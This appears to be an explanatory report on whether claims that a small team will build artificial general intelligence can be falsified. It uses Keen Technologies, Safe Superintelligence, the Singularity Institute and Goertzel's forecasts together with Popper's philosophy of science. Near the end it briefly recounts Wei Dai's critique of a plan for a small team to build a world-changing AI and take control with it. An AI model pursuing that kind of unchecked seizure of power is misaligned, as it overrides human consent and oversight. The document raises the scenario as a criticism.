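# Can the claim that a small team will build artificial general intelligence be tested?

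## The claim and the people who have made it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Since the late 1990s, several small groups have said that they, or a group like theirs, could build AGI without the staff of a large company. In this report, a small-team claim is any claim that a group far smaller than a leading AI laboratory can or will build AGI. The choice between "can" and "will" greatly affects whether anyone could prove such a claim wrong.

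### What AGI means

According to Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI began as a rallying term for researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when most of their colleagues had given up on the idea. Its meaning has since drifted, partly because it covers both how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them, which vary separately. In Musser's comparison, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text) were clumsy but general. Anyone who cares mainly about breadth can agree with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived some years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, cares about efficiency. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than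 a person and would learn better from far less reading, and today's systems are nowhere near that.

The Singularity Institute was a non-profit that set out first to build AI and later to study its risks. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, understood the Institute to mean by AGI a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which most people would now call superintelligence.

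Business leaders have added their own definitions of AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here, but his test was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, by which he meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the belief that AGI is close rests on mistaking imitation for intelligence. All three were talking about much the same systems, some months before OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. A loose definition makes the goal easier for a small team to reach, but by the loosest definitions the large companies have already reached it.

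### What counts as small

Some of the teams have been tiny. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* profiled the video-game programmer John Carmack in 2023, when he had raised $20 million for his AGI company, Keen Technologies. He had hired two people, an engineer and a chief financial officer, who was his brother. Carmack worked in an upstairs room of his house.

Other groups have a few dozen people. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has about 50. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory, had "a couple dozen" when it raised $1 billion in October 2026 (Rojas 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). Its founders talk about training models on less data and getting more work out of each chip. They may be aiming for AGI, but that is not what they are pitching to investors, so the company is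 a better example of a small team than of the claim that such a team will build AGI.

Just as often, "small" means small compared with larger companies. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial, error and reward), joined Keen in 2023 and called it "a small team" compared with companies that have thousands of technical staff (Taproot Edmonton, *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*, 2023). OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. By that comparison, a laboratory of 230 people is also small, at about a twentieth of OpenAI's March 2026 size.

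Headcount can mislead, though, because teams of similar size can have very different amounts of money. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the total SSI has raised at $7 billion, and FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) puts it at about $8 billion. Both figures come to roughly $150 million per employee. In early 2023, Keen had less than $7 million for each of its three employees. Someone who said twenty years ago that a handful of clever people could build AGI was probably not picturing fifty people with billions of dollars to spend on chips. If SSI succeeded, that would support the older claim only weakly.

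### Claimants and doubters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build AI themselves. Yudkowsky soon came to believe that a carelessly designed AGI would be a catastrophe, and the Institute shifted to studying how to make AGI safe. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

Ben Goertzel did as much as anyone to popularize the term AGI. Since the late 1990s he has led several modestly funded projects, including the companies Webmind and Novamente and the open-source project OpenCog, and he now works at the SingularityNET Foundation. He told Musser that in the early days people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase."

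Carmack came to AGI late, when he was already famous. Before he founded Keen in 2022, he had co-founded id Software, the studio behind Doom and Quake, run a rocket company, and served as chief technology officer of the virtual-reality firm Oculus. In July 2026 Sutton, Keen's best-known researcher, and his former student Khurram Javed left to start Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton praised Carmack and said the pair wanted "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence." The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* reports that they hope to build an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

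Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against the claim in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both then wrote. Hanson expects progress in AI, as in most technologies, to come from many modest improvements spread over many organisations, which would make it unlikely that a small group could pull far ahead of everyone else.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He thought the institute's main argument was poorly made, and he saw no specific evidence that its people were suited to the task they had set themselves.

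Two years earlier, a critic using the name multifoliaterose had posted a series of complaints on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. One was that Yudkowsky was damaging the cause by making large claims for the importance of his own work that outsiders had no good reason to believe.

The doubters' arguments differ in scope. Hanson's argument applies to any small team. Karnofsky and multifoliaterose were judging one organisation, so someone could agree with everything they wrote and still think that a different small team might build artificial general intelligence.

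### Small laboratories in late 2026

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 come from very large companies, led by OpenAI and Anthropic. But investors have put tens of billions of dollars into "neolabs", research companies mostly started in the past two years, many by people who had left Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) gives their stated mission as superintelligence, which includes AGI and goes beyond it. SSI describes its plan as a "straight-shot" sprint to safe superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver launched in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and now has seven people it calls cofounders. Silver is betting on reinforcement learning. Reflection AI has grown from roughly 60 people to about 230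 in a year and released its first model in October. According to FutureSearch, that model scored 30 on an index that ranks models by ability, while the fifth-ranked model scored 54. Rojas gives two counts of such companies, one of more than 40 with over $40 billion between them and another of 29 with $23 billion.

### Judging the claim before the outcome

A donor who has to decide this year whether to give cannot wait to see whether a small team succeeds. Karnofsky wrote about the Singularity Institute because GiveWell's readers kept asking about it, and he declined to recommend it. He admitted that he had no tight case against the value of its work because, he said, its arguments were too vague to permit one. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, read a draft and broadly agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted the reply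 in the Institute's favour. He also explained how people could change his mind, so his own position was open to correction in a way that he thought the Institute's was not.

Investors can back a small team without thinking it is likely to build AGI. Bryan Chambers of Capital Factory, one of Keen's backers, told Dallas Innovates that with a founder like Carmack "it's shots on goal that matter", and that any progress towards AGI would be valuable even if Keen never got there. If success were worth a trillion dollars and investors who put in $20 million held a tenth of the company, they would break even on average with a one in 5,000 chance of success. So investment by serious people is only weak evidence that they think a small team is likely to build AGI. Donors had made a similar argument to Karnofsky, that the stakes were high enough for even a tiny chance of the Institute's being right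 to justify a gift. He rejected it, and noted that prominent people at the Institute seemed to reject it too.

A rising valuation does not show that the research is going well. Flapping Airplanes went from a valuation of $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months, during which it had no product and no revenue. In August 2026, some SSI investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever for signs of progress, and Globes relayed one investor's claim that a first model was days away. In late October, Rojas still described SSI as having no public research or product. Much of the Globes story is rumour, but investors do have trouble judging progress, because a laboratory that publishes nothing looks much the same from outside whether it is close to success or stuck.

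FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated when each of six neolabs would first have a frontier model, meaning one among the best of its day. The middle estimate for SSI was April 2031, within a range from late 2027 to the middle of 2039. For Ineffable it was October 2036, and the range had no upper end because the lab might never get there. FutureSearch concluded that the neolabs' chances of being competitive for AGI were "obviously low". This conclusion depends heavily on another forecast, that the large companies will reach superhuman capability around 2031. Readers who expect today's methods to stall, as some of the neolabs' founders do, have less reason to accept this conclusion. FutureSearch grants that if AMI Labs, the company of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, is right, its success will barely show up on the measures used.

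A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "Keen will build AGI by the end of 2030" is falsifiable, provided people agree on what AGI is, because 2030 could end with no such system in existence. "A small team could build AGI some day" has no date on which anyone could check it. Speakers can move from one kind of claim to the other within a sentence. When Sutton discussed in 2023 whether Keen could compete with the giants, he told his audience that "we think we can, or at least we can make a contribution", and it is very hard to fail at making a contribution.

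Stated odds are a probability that a person publicly attaches to a claim. Carmack, for example, gave a 60% chance of initial success by 2030, and so acknowledged a 40% chance of failure. A donor or an investor can judge from stated odds how confident the speaker is, but can't from a phrase like "we think we can".

A resolution condition is the wording, fixed in advance, that specifies what outcome settles a bet or forecast, by when and on whose judgment. "Initial success" would not be enough by itself, because two honest people could disagree about whether the same prototype qualified. FutureSearch had a related problem with its six laboratories. Its first condition was a place in the top five of a recognised index, but SSI releases nothing, so it would have failed whatever it had built. FutureSearch therefore allowed laboratories that don't release their models to qualify through credible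 reporting and independent expert assessment that the model is of frontier class. Somebody must still decide which reports and experts are credible, and a laboratory could meet either condition with a model that nobody would call AGI.

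## Which forms of the claim could be shown false

The claim that a small team will build AGI could mean at least five different things, and different observations would disprove each of them. The table gives an example of each, using Keen wherever the claim needs a named team. The 60% is Carmack's figure for initial success.

| Form | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | Some small team can build AGI | No observation |
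| Conditional prediction | Keen will build AGI if it gets full funding | Keen gets full funding and still fails |
| Dated prediction | Keen will build AGI by the end of 2030 | 2030 ends and Keen has no AGI |
| Stated odds | Keen has a 60% chance of building AGI by the end of 2030 | No single outcome |
| First-builder claim | The first AGI will come from a small team | A large laboratory builds AGI before any small team does |

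Nothing that happens to Keen would strictly contradict either the possibility claim or the stated odds, though the reasons are quite different.

### Why nobody can refute "some small team can"

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate science from everything else. He compared the laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that no perpetual motion machine exists, so a single working one would refute it.

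Statements that something exists, by contrast, can be proved but not disproved. One white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but nobody can search the whole world, past and future, to show that there are none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns, since failing to find one here does not show that there are none somewhere else.

A single success would prove the claim that some small team can build AGI, but even a hundred failures would not disprove it, because the next team might succeed. The word "can" makes the claim weaker still, since it could be true even if no small team ever tried. Only a general law could contradict it, such as a law that nobody can build AGI without spending $100 billion on computing. That law would also be a theory, which a small team could refute by succeeding.

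Popper added that an existence claim, though untestable alone, can be part of a theory that people can test. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr used his theory to work out several of the properties it should have. In the same way, someone could support the possibility claim with a theory of why a small team would be enough, perhaps that intelligence depends on a few simple ideas and needs little computing power. If that theory failed a test, the advocate would lose that reason to believe the possibility claim, though the claim could still be true.

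### What a name, a date and a condition add

Setting a date does the most to make the claim refutable. In a later note to his book, Popper explained that a prediction can't be refuted if it sets no limit on when the thing has to turn up. If someone predicts only that a coin will land tails eventually, a thousand heads in a row don't contradict the prediction. Genin (2022) points out in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* that people can refute the claim that bread will stop being nourishing some time next week, but not the claim that it will stop on some day in the future.

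The claim is easier to test if it names the team. "Some small team will build AGI by the end of 2030" is falsifiable in principle, but to refute it someone would have to rule out every small team in the world, including any that work in secret. To refute "Keen will build AGI by the end of 2030", they would have to check only one company. A name helps much less without a date, because "Keen will build AGI" could not be shown false until the company closed.

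A conditional prediction is wrong only if the condition holds and the result doesn't follow. Goertzel, for instance, has made forecasts that depended on funding. If the money never comes, the prediction remains untested. If some of it comes, people can argue about whether it was enough, unless the forecaster named a sum. Keen could more plausibly blame a failure on too little money than SSI, which has raised billions. The prediction also needs a time limit that starts when the money arrives. Otherwise a team that has spent everything can say it needs more time.

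### Odds on a single company

Statements of probability caused Popper more trouble than any other kind. Suppose someone estimates that a coin is fair, and it then lands heads a hundred times in a row. Any sensible person would drop the estimate. But a fair coin has a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of doing this, and in a long enough series of tosses we should expect it to happen somewhere. So no finite set of results logically contradicts the estimate, and by Popper's own standard it would have no empirical content. He admitted that this looked fatal to his theory, because physicists do test probabilities.

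Popper dealt with this problem by proposing that scientists should never attribute a reproducible effect to an accumulation of accidents. A single freak result doesn't count against a probability estimate, because nobody can repeat it to find out what happened. If experimenters can get the same deviation repeatedly, they should treat the estimate as falsified. Popper accepted that adopting this rule was a decision and that logic alone did not require it. According to Genin, there is still no generally accepted answer to when data have falsified a statistical hypothesis.

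The rule doesn't help with Carmack's 60%, because Keen will reach the end of 2030 only once. Genin's own definitions don't help either, because they require a method that becomes almost certain to reject a false hypothesis as the sample grows, and a sample of one company can't grow. If Carmack had said 99.9% and Keen then failed, most people would conclude that he had been badly wrong, but a failure after a forecast of 60% would tell them very little.

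It is also unclear what the 60% is a percentage of. Popper pointed out that a man's chance of dying within a given period depends on whether we class him by age or by occupation. We could likewise class Keen with companies that have famous founders, with well-funded AI start-ups, or with small teams that have set out to build AGI. The last group has no agreed success so far. Popper was willing to treat odds on a single event as an admission of how little we know about it, provided that they rested on a testable frequency. Carmack's 60% rests on no such frequency. People can still score a forecaster's odds over many predictions, but that tests the forecaster's record and cannot refute any one prediction.

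### How Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, sorted predictions about AI into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions say when AI will reach some milestone, as when Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold, for example that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
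- Plans say that anyone who carries out a particular plan will succeed, for example by scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about obstacles or about the whole field, such as the claim that AI needs a new theory of knowledge.

The dated prediction about Keen is a timeline, and the prediction that depends on funding is a plan. The first-builder claim fits best as a scenario, because it says that if anyone builds AGI, a small team will do so first. The possibility claim belongs with the metastatements, if it belongs anywhere. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and by that definition the bare possibility claim isn't one. Stated odds have no type of their own. When a forecaster gave a year with a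 50% chance, Armstrong recorded only the year.

Timelines are the easiest to test, since many already say what will happen and by when. But people often choose distant dates. Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 from experts, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years in the future. Non-experts and people whose dates had already passed favoured the same range. Some observers suspect that predictors prefer such dates because they are near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala thought the experts' figures were weak evidence for this kind of preference. Keen's target of 2030 was only seven years off in 2023, so it can be tested sooner than a prediction in that range.

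Small teams have particular difficulty predicting when they will succeed. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by grind, meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Insight is much harder to date, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. A small team can't beat a company with thousands of staff by grind, so it normally has to rely on an insight. It may therefore predict a date that can be tested but have very little basis for choosing it.

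Plans and scenarios apply only where their conditions hold. Armstrong and Sotala noted that each added condition makes a prediction more likely to be true but less informative about the future. People who judge a plan also have to rely on experts, unless the plan includes predictions they can check along the way. The 2014 paper classed as a plan a 1955 proposal by four researchers for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. The researchers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more problems, including language and self-improvement, in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, but turned out to be very wrong. However, the Dartmouth group had promised only "a significant advance", and a determined defender could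 still argue about what that meant.

Armstrong and his co-authors recommended extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version of a metastatement. The philosopher John Lucas had argued from Gödel's theorem that AI was impossible, and they took from this the weaker prediction that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AIs. They warned against using the method to weaken claims one dislikes or strengthen claims one favours. Someone could extract from the possibility claim, for example, the prediction that a team of under a hundred people will build AGI before 2040. They would have to admit that they had added the date and the headcount, and the person who made the original claim could disown both.

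### "A small team" and "this small team"

It's easy to slide from thinking that some small team will succeed to thinking that a particular one will. Suppose that 500 teams are trying and that each has a 0.1% chance. Each team then has a 99.9% chance of failing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

So a person could consistently think that there is a good chance that some small team will build AGI and that each small team they have met will almost certainly fail. An investor who backs one team because of the 39% figure gets only a 0.1% chance of success. The 39% also depends heavily on the number of teams. Rojas's larger count of neolabs was a little over 40. With 40 teams at 0.1% each, the chance of at least one success is only about 4%, and each team would need a chance of about 1.2% for the total to reach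 39%.

The calculation assumes that each team's chance of success is independent of the others'. That is hard to believe of real laboratories, because many of the neolabs' founders came from the same few companies and learned the same methods. Silver is relying on reinforcement learning, which Sutton helped to found, so if that approach fails, Ineffable and Oak Lab may well both fail. Similarly, Armstrong and Sotala wrote that AI would be easier to predict if several different insights could each lead to it separately, but they thought we would need good grounds for assuming so.

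Suppose there is a 1% chance that a small team can build AGI at all, and that if one can, each team has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each team's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of the 500 succeeds is now only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that no small team can. If instead one team's success always ruled out success for the rest, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 50%. Depending on how the teams' outcomes are correlated, the same 0.1% per team is compatible with an overall chance of anything from 0.1% to 50%.

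If the teams' results are independent, failures also do little to lower the probability of the general claim. When 50 of the 500 teams fail, the chance that some team succeeds drops only from 39% to 36%. In the version with a shared cause, the same 50 failures cut it from 1% to about 0.005%. Anyone who dismisses a long run of failed AGI projects by saying that somebody will succeed is assuming something like independence, and should explain why the projects failed for unrelated reasons.

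### If a large laboratory gets there first

The first-builder claim may already be false. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after a training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang declared a few days later that OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI is not a small team, so if Huang is right and no small team reached AGI earlier, the first AGI did not come from one.

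Many experts don't accept that Astra is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge by. So even if Huang, Walsh and Johnson agree about what Astra can do, Huang should regard the first-builder claim as refuted, Walsh should regard it as open, and Johnson should doubt that anyone can say.

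According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that every test ends with people agreeing to accept some statement about what happened. He compared this to a jury's verdict, which follows known rules and which a court can later overturn. He also wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. People who believe a small team will build AGI never agreed with their critics on what would count as AGI, and no one has been appointed to decide. A believer who now says that Astra isn't AGI may be applying a standard they have held for years, or may have raised their standard last September. Outsiders can't tell which unless the believer wrote the standard down.

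Even if people agree about Astra, they can't refute the first-builder claim until they are satisfied that no small team built AGI earlier and kept quiet about it, and some laboratories, such as SSI, release nothing. The claim also has no deadline, so it can't be refuted if nobody ever builds AGI.

None of this would disprove the claim that a small team could build AGI. Even if everyone agreed that Astra was AGI, a small team might still be able to build one too. A believer can therefore switch from "a small team will be first" to "a small team could still do it" without admitting a mistake. Critics should note which claim the believer originally made.

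### Whether falsifiability asks too much

Falsifiability may be too strict a standard for forecasts. Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of thinking, and he accepted that unscientific theories could be enlightening. A claim that nobody can refute may well be true. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is useful to a farmer even though a dry day doesn't refute it. Insisting on refutable predictions could also make forecasters less honest. Someone who thinks Keen has a 60% chance of succeeding would have to say that it will succeed or that it won't, and either statement would overstate their confidence.

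The usual reply is that a claim nobody can score gives other people no reason to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". They were writing about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but the point applies here too. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they wrote, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence.

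The objection is a good defence of stated odds, but a much weaker defence of the possibility claim. "Keen has a 60% chance by the end of 2030" cannot be refuted, but it names a team and a date, so people can record the result and consider it alongside the forecaster's other predictions.

The reply goes too far if it means that nobody should ever act on a claim they can't score. A donor persuaded by a good argument that AGI needs only a few ideas could reasonably support people looking for them. But the donor is then relying on the argument, so it has to be specific enough to check for flaws. Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute's arguments were too vague for that.

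## Three named projects and what their predictions said

Small groups were making large claims about AI before the field had a settled name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the Dartmouth proposal in 1955.

The first paragraph of their proposal makes three statements, some much easier to prove wrong than others. The four men first conjectured that a machine could "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence, once someone had described it precisely enough. No summer's work could have contradicted that conjecture. They then promised "an attempt" to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. They could keep that promise just by trying. They predicted a result only in the last statement, about "a significant advance" in one summer.

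All the problems were much harder than the proposers thought. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the proposers were confident because they had spent their careers making simple models of complicated problems and getting them to work, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do, so there was no obvious reason to think understanding English would be harder. But there was some reason for doubt even then, because the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, and anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues thought the proposal would have been close to ideal if the proposers had admitted they didn't know which parts would be hard.

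In 2014 one could still write that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth group's tasks. The language task has since been completed, but it took more than sixty years and far more people and computing power than the group had.

Armstrong and colleagues also recommend judging a prediction by what its author wrote at the time rather than by later explanations, because people tend to remember their old predictions as better than they were. This is difficult for the three projects below because the best-known version of each prediction differs from what the person said.

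### The Singularity Institute's target

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how to create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event Yudkowsky called the Singularity. He proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He thought the target date "should be set at 2010, with 2005 being preferable", but added that this was "not the most likely date". He wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it".

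Yudkowsky based the target on when he expected nanotechnology to arrive, not on how long he thought the work would take. He was afraid that nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build things atom by atom, would lead to a war that killed everyone, and he wanted AI to arrive first. His best guesses, assuming the world carried on at its current rate and nobody intervened, were about 2010 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI. AI therefore had to come ten years early, by 2010.

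A student who says an essay has to be finished by Friday isn't predicting that it will be. Similarly, the Institute's failure to build an AI by 2010 shows that the plan didn't work, not that Yudkowsky had a false belief about when AI would come.

His target rested on a forecast about nanotechnology that was wrong, or at least very unlucky. He had put a 95% chance on the technology arriving between 2002 and 2020, then moved his dates earlier after reading about new breakthroughs and investments. Nothing like the technology he feared had appeared by the end of 2020.

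Yudkowsky guessed that the project would need about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. This would pay for two programmers, including himself. With a major sponsor, the staff could grow to a couple of dozen. He thought that this might be too few to finish by 2005 or 2010 but would probably be enough "given unlimited time". Nobody could ever show that last prediction to be wrong, because it has no deadline.

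Yudkowsky's original plan was not really a claim about a small team. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding. He wanted thousands of volunteers to help write the software and an industry to grow up around it. He also said that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity.

Yudkowsky made the small-team claim in a note he added to the document after the Institute's founding in July 2000. He called much of the document obsolete. The Institute now planned for "a private research team" to design the seed AI, and it might not need to start an industry. Yudkowsky explained that he understood the problem better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. If it proved harder than expected, the Institute could fall back on the old plan.

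### What Yudkowsky actually expected

Yudkowsky also made ordinary predictions. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of a mailing list, remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity seemed to have moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky said the main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", which is a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and nanotechnology had moved faster than he expected.

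His last reason concerned his own plans. He had stopped joking about whether he would ever draw a pension and had started asking how soon he would need to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity. Someone planning for that should use an early date, in case it comes sooner than expected. So even his guess may have been partly a target.

Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that Fehlinger could "go ahead and rely on it". This is probably his riskiest claim about dates in these documents, and it was wrong. OpenAI didn't suggest that it had reached AGI until September 2026, and Yudkowsky had meant something more intelligent than people.

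Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes another prediction from 2001, that the Institute's own "final stage AI" would become more intelligent than humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". This prediction specifies both a team and a final date, and no such AI existed by the end of 2020. Garfinkel counts it as a failed prediction. He also warns that he looked for Yudkowsky's bad predictions, and that a full survey would make the record look better.

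Some readers later objected that Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine had unfairly used 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction. They had a point. By Yudkowsky's own account, his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and he had moved both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. He therefore thought it unlikely to happen before 2005. However, he had also called 2005 his preferred target, and had said that he would have a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. It isn't surprising that people confused the target, the lower end of the range and the conditional prediction, since all three used the same year.

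Nobody gave him a hundred million dollars a year, so the conditional prediction remains untested. The complaint about Kelly doesn't make the range correct, because 2020 has passed too.

### Disavowing a prediction

Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel puts the cut-off at about 2003. As Garfinkel remembers it, when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he was slow to see that AI could be dangerous and doesn't discuss his record of predicting dates.

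Anyone measuring how often such predictions come true has to count the ones that forecasters later withdrew. Leaving them out would make the record look better each time a forecaster changed his mind. Counting them doesn't mean holding a man in his forties to every opinion he had at 21, which would be unreasonable.

The disavowal is also narrower than it seems, because Yudkowsky continued to think that a small team could build AGI. In 2005, according to Garfinkel, he wrote that the Institute's new theory might let the project "get by with fewer people", although they would have to be brilliant. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he still pictured a programming team that has some deep insights, goes down into a basement and comes out with an AI that can reprogram itself. As Garfinkel quotes them, neither statement predicts when this would happen, which made the claim Yudkowsky kept harder to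 refute than the one he gave up.

### How people judge the plan now

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) looks back at the Institute's plan around 2013, when the Institute had just become MIRI. By then the aim was to build a "Friendly" AI, powerful enough to change the world and designed to have good goals. Dai had argued against the Institute's plans since 2004. He thinks people could have known at the time that this plan was bad, even without knowing how hard it would be to give an AI good goals.

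Dai objects that a small team would have been dangerous if it had succeeded. He doesn't think a few people could have found every hidden safety problem in time, so they could never have been confident enough to switch the system on, and only a reckless team would have done so. He points to cryptography, where researchers have found flaws years after a security proof was published, even though the problem is simpler and the whole field can check the work. He also objects that the plan would have given a small group enormous power without other people's consent, which most would have refused if they had known about it.

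Steven Byrnes, who replied partly as a devil's advocate, thought that any project that builds a superintelligence will have most of these faults, and that Dai therefore needed to compare the plan with a better one. Dai had also blamed the plan for encouraging the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Byrnes doubted this, and guessed that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to fail to build any powerful AI.

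Neither argument is much evidence about whether a small team *can* build AGI. Dai's would hold even if one could. But the discussion showed how hard it is to establish what an organisation claimed only twelve years earlier. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, objected when Dai described MIRI as planning to build the AI itself and take over the world with it. He remembered a plan to do technical research and build up a field. Dai changed the wording and added an old sentence that another reader had found, which said that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI. If a functional equivalent counts, the prediction could still come true after MIRI gave up.

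### Goertzel's ten years

In 2006 Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said that seven years were left, according to a rather mocking report in The New Atlantis (2009). The reporter added that the ten-year prediction had come with the caveat "if we really tried". Goertzel, who was then running Novamente, ended by telling the audience that the project needed money and C++ programmers.

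Both talks pointed to 2016, so Goertzel deserves some credit for not moving the date. But 2016 came and went without AGI. Whether this refutes him depends on the caveat:

| | AGI by 2016 | No AGI by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People really tried | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
| People did not really try | Prediction untested | Prediction untested |

Goertzel's defenders can say that his project probably didn't get the effort he had in mind, since he was still asking for programmers three years into a ten-year project. This defence is reasonable and may well be true.

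However, it fits badly with the countdown. If the ten years begin only when people start really trying, and in 2009 they hadn't started, ten years should still have remained. By subtracting three years, Goertzel implied that the effort was already under way. A defender can answer that it had begun in 2006 and later lost its funding, or that "seven years" was a bit of showmanship. But both answers rely on information outside the prediction, because "really tried" doesn't specify an amount of money, a number of people or a starting date. Yudkowsky at least gave a figure that someone could check, a hundred million dollars a year.

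It is also unclear whom Goertzel meant by "we". If he meant his own team, the test depends on how much money his projects received between 2006 and 2016. His appeal in 2009 suggests that they had less than he wanted, but not how much less. By late 2024 SingularityNET, which he had founded, was offering developers more than $1 million in grants for work on beneficial AGI, according to TechRadar's *'Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad'*. This was eight years after the deadline, so it is weak evidence of what his projects had before 2016. A defender could also argue that the real effort started only when money of that kind became available, in which case the ten years would have started late too and the prediction might still be open.

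If "we" meant everyone who works on AI, the field has now received many times the money the prediction called for. Most of it has gone to companies that Goertzel doesn't run and to methods that he thinks are not enough by themselves. This reading would make the prediction easier to test, but the prediction would no longer be about a small team.

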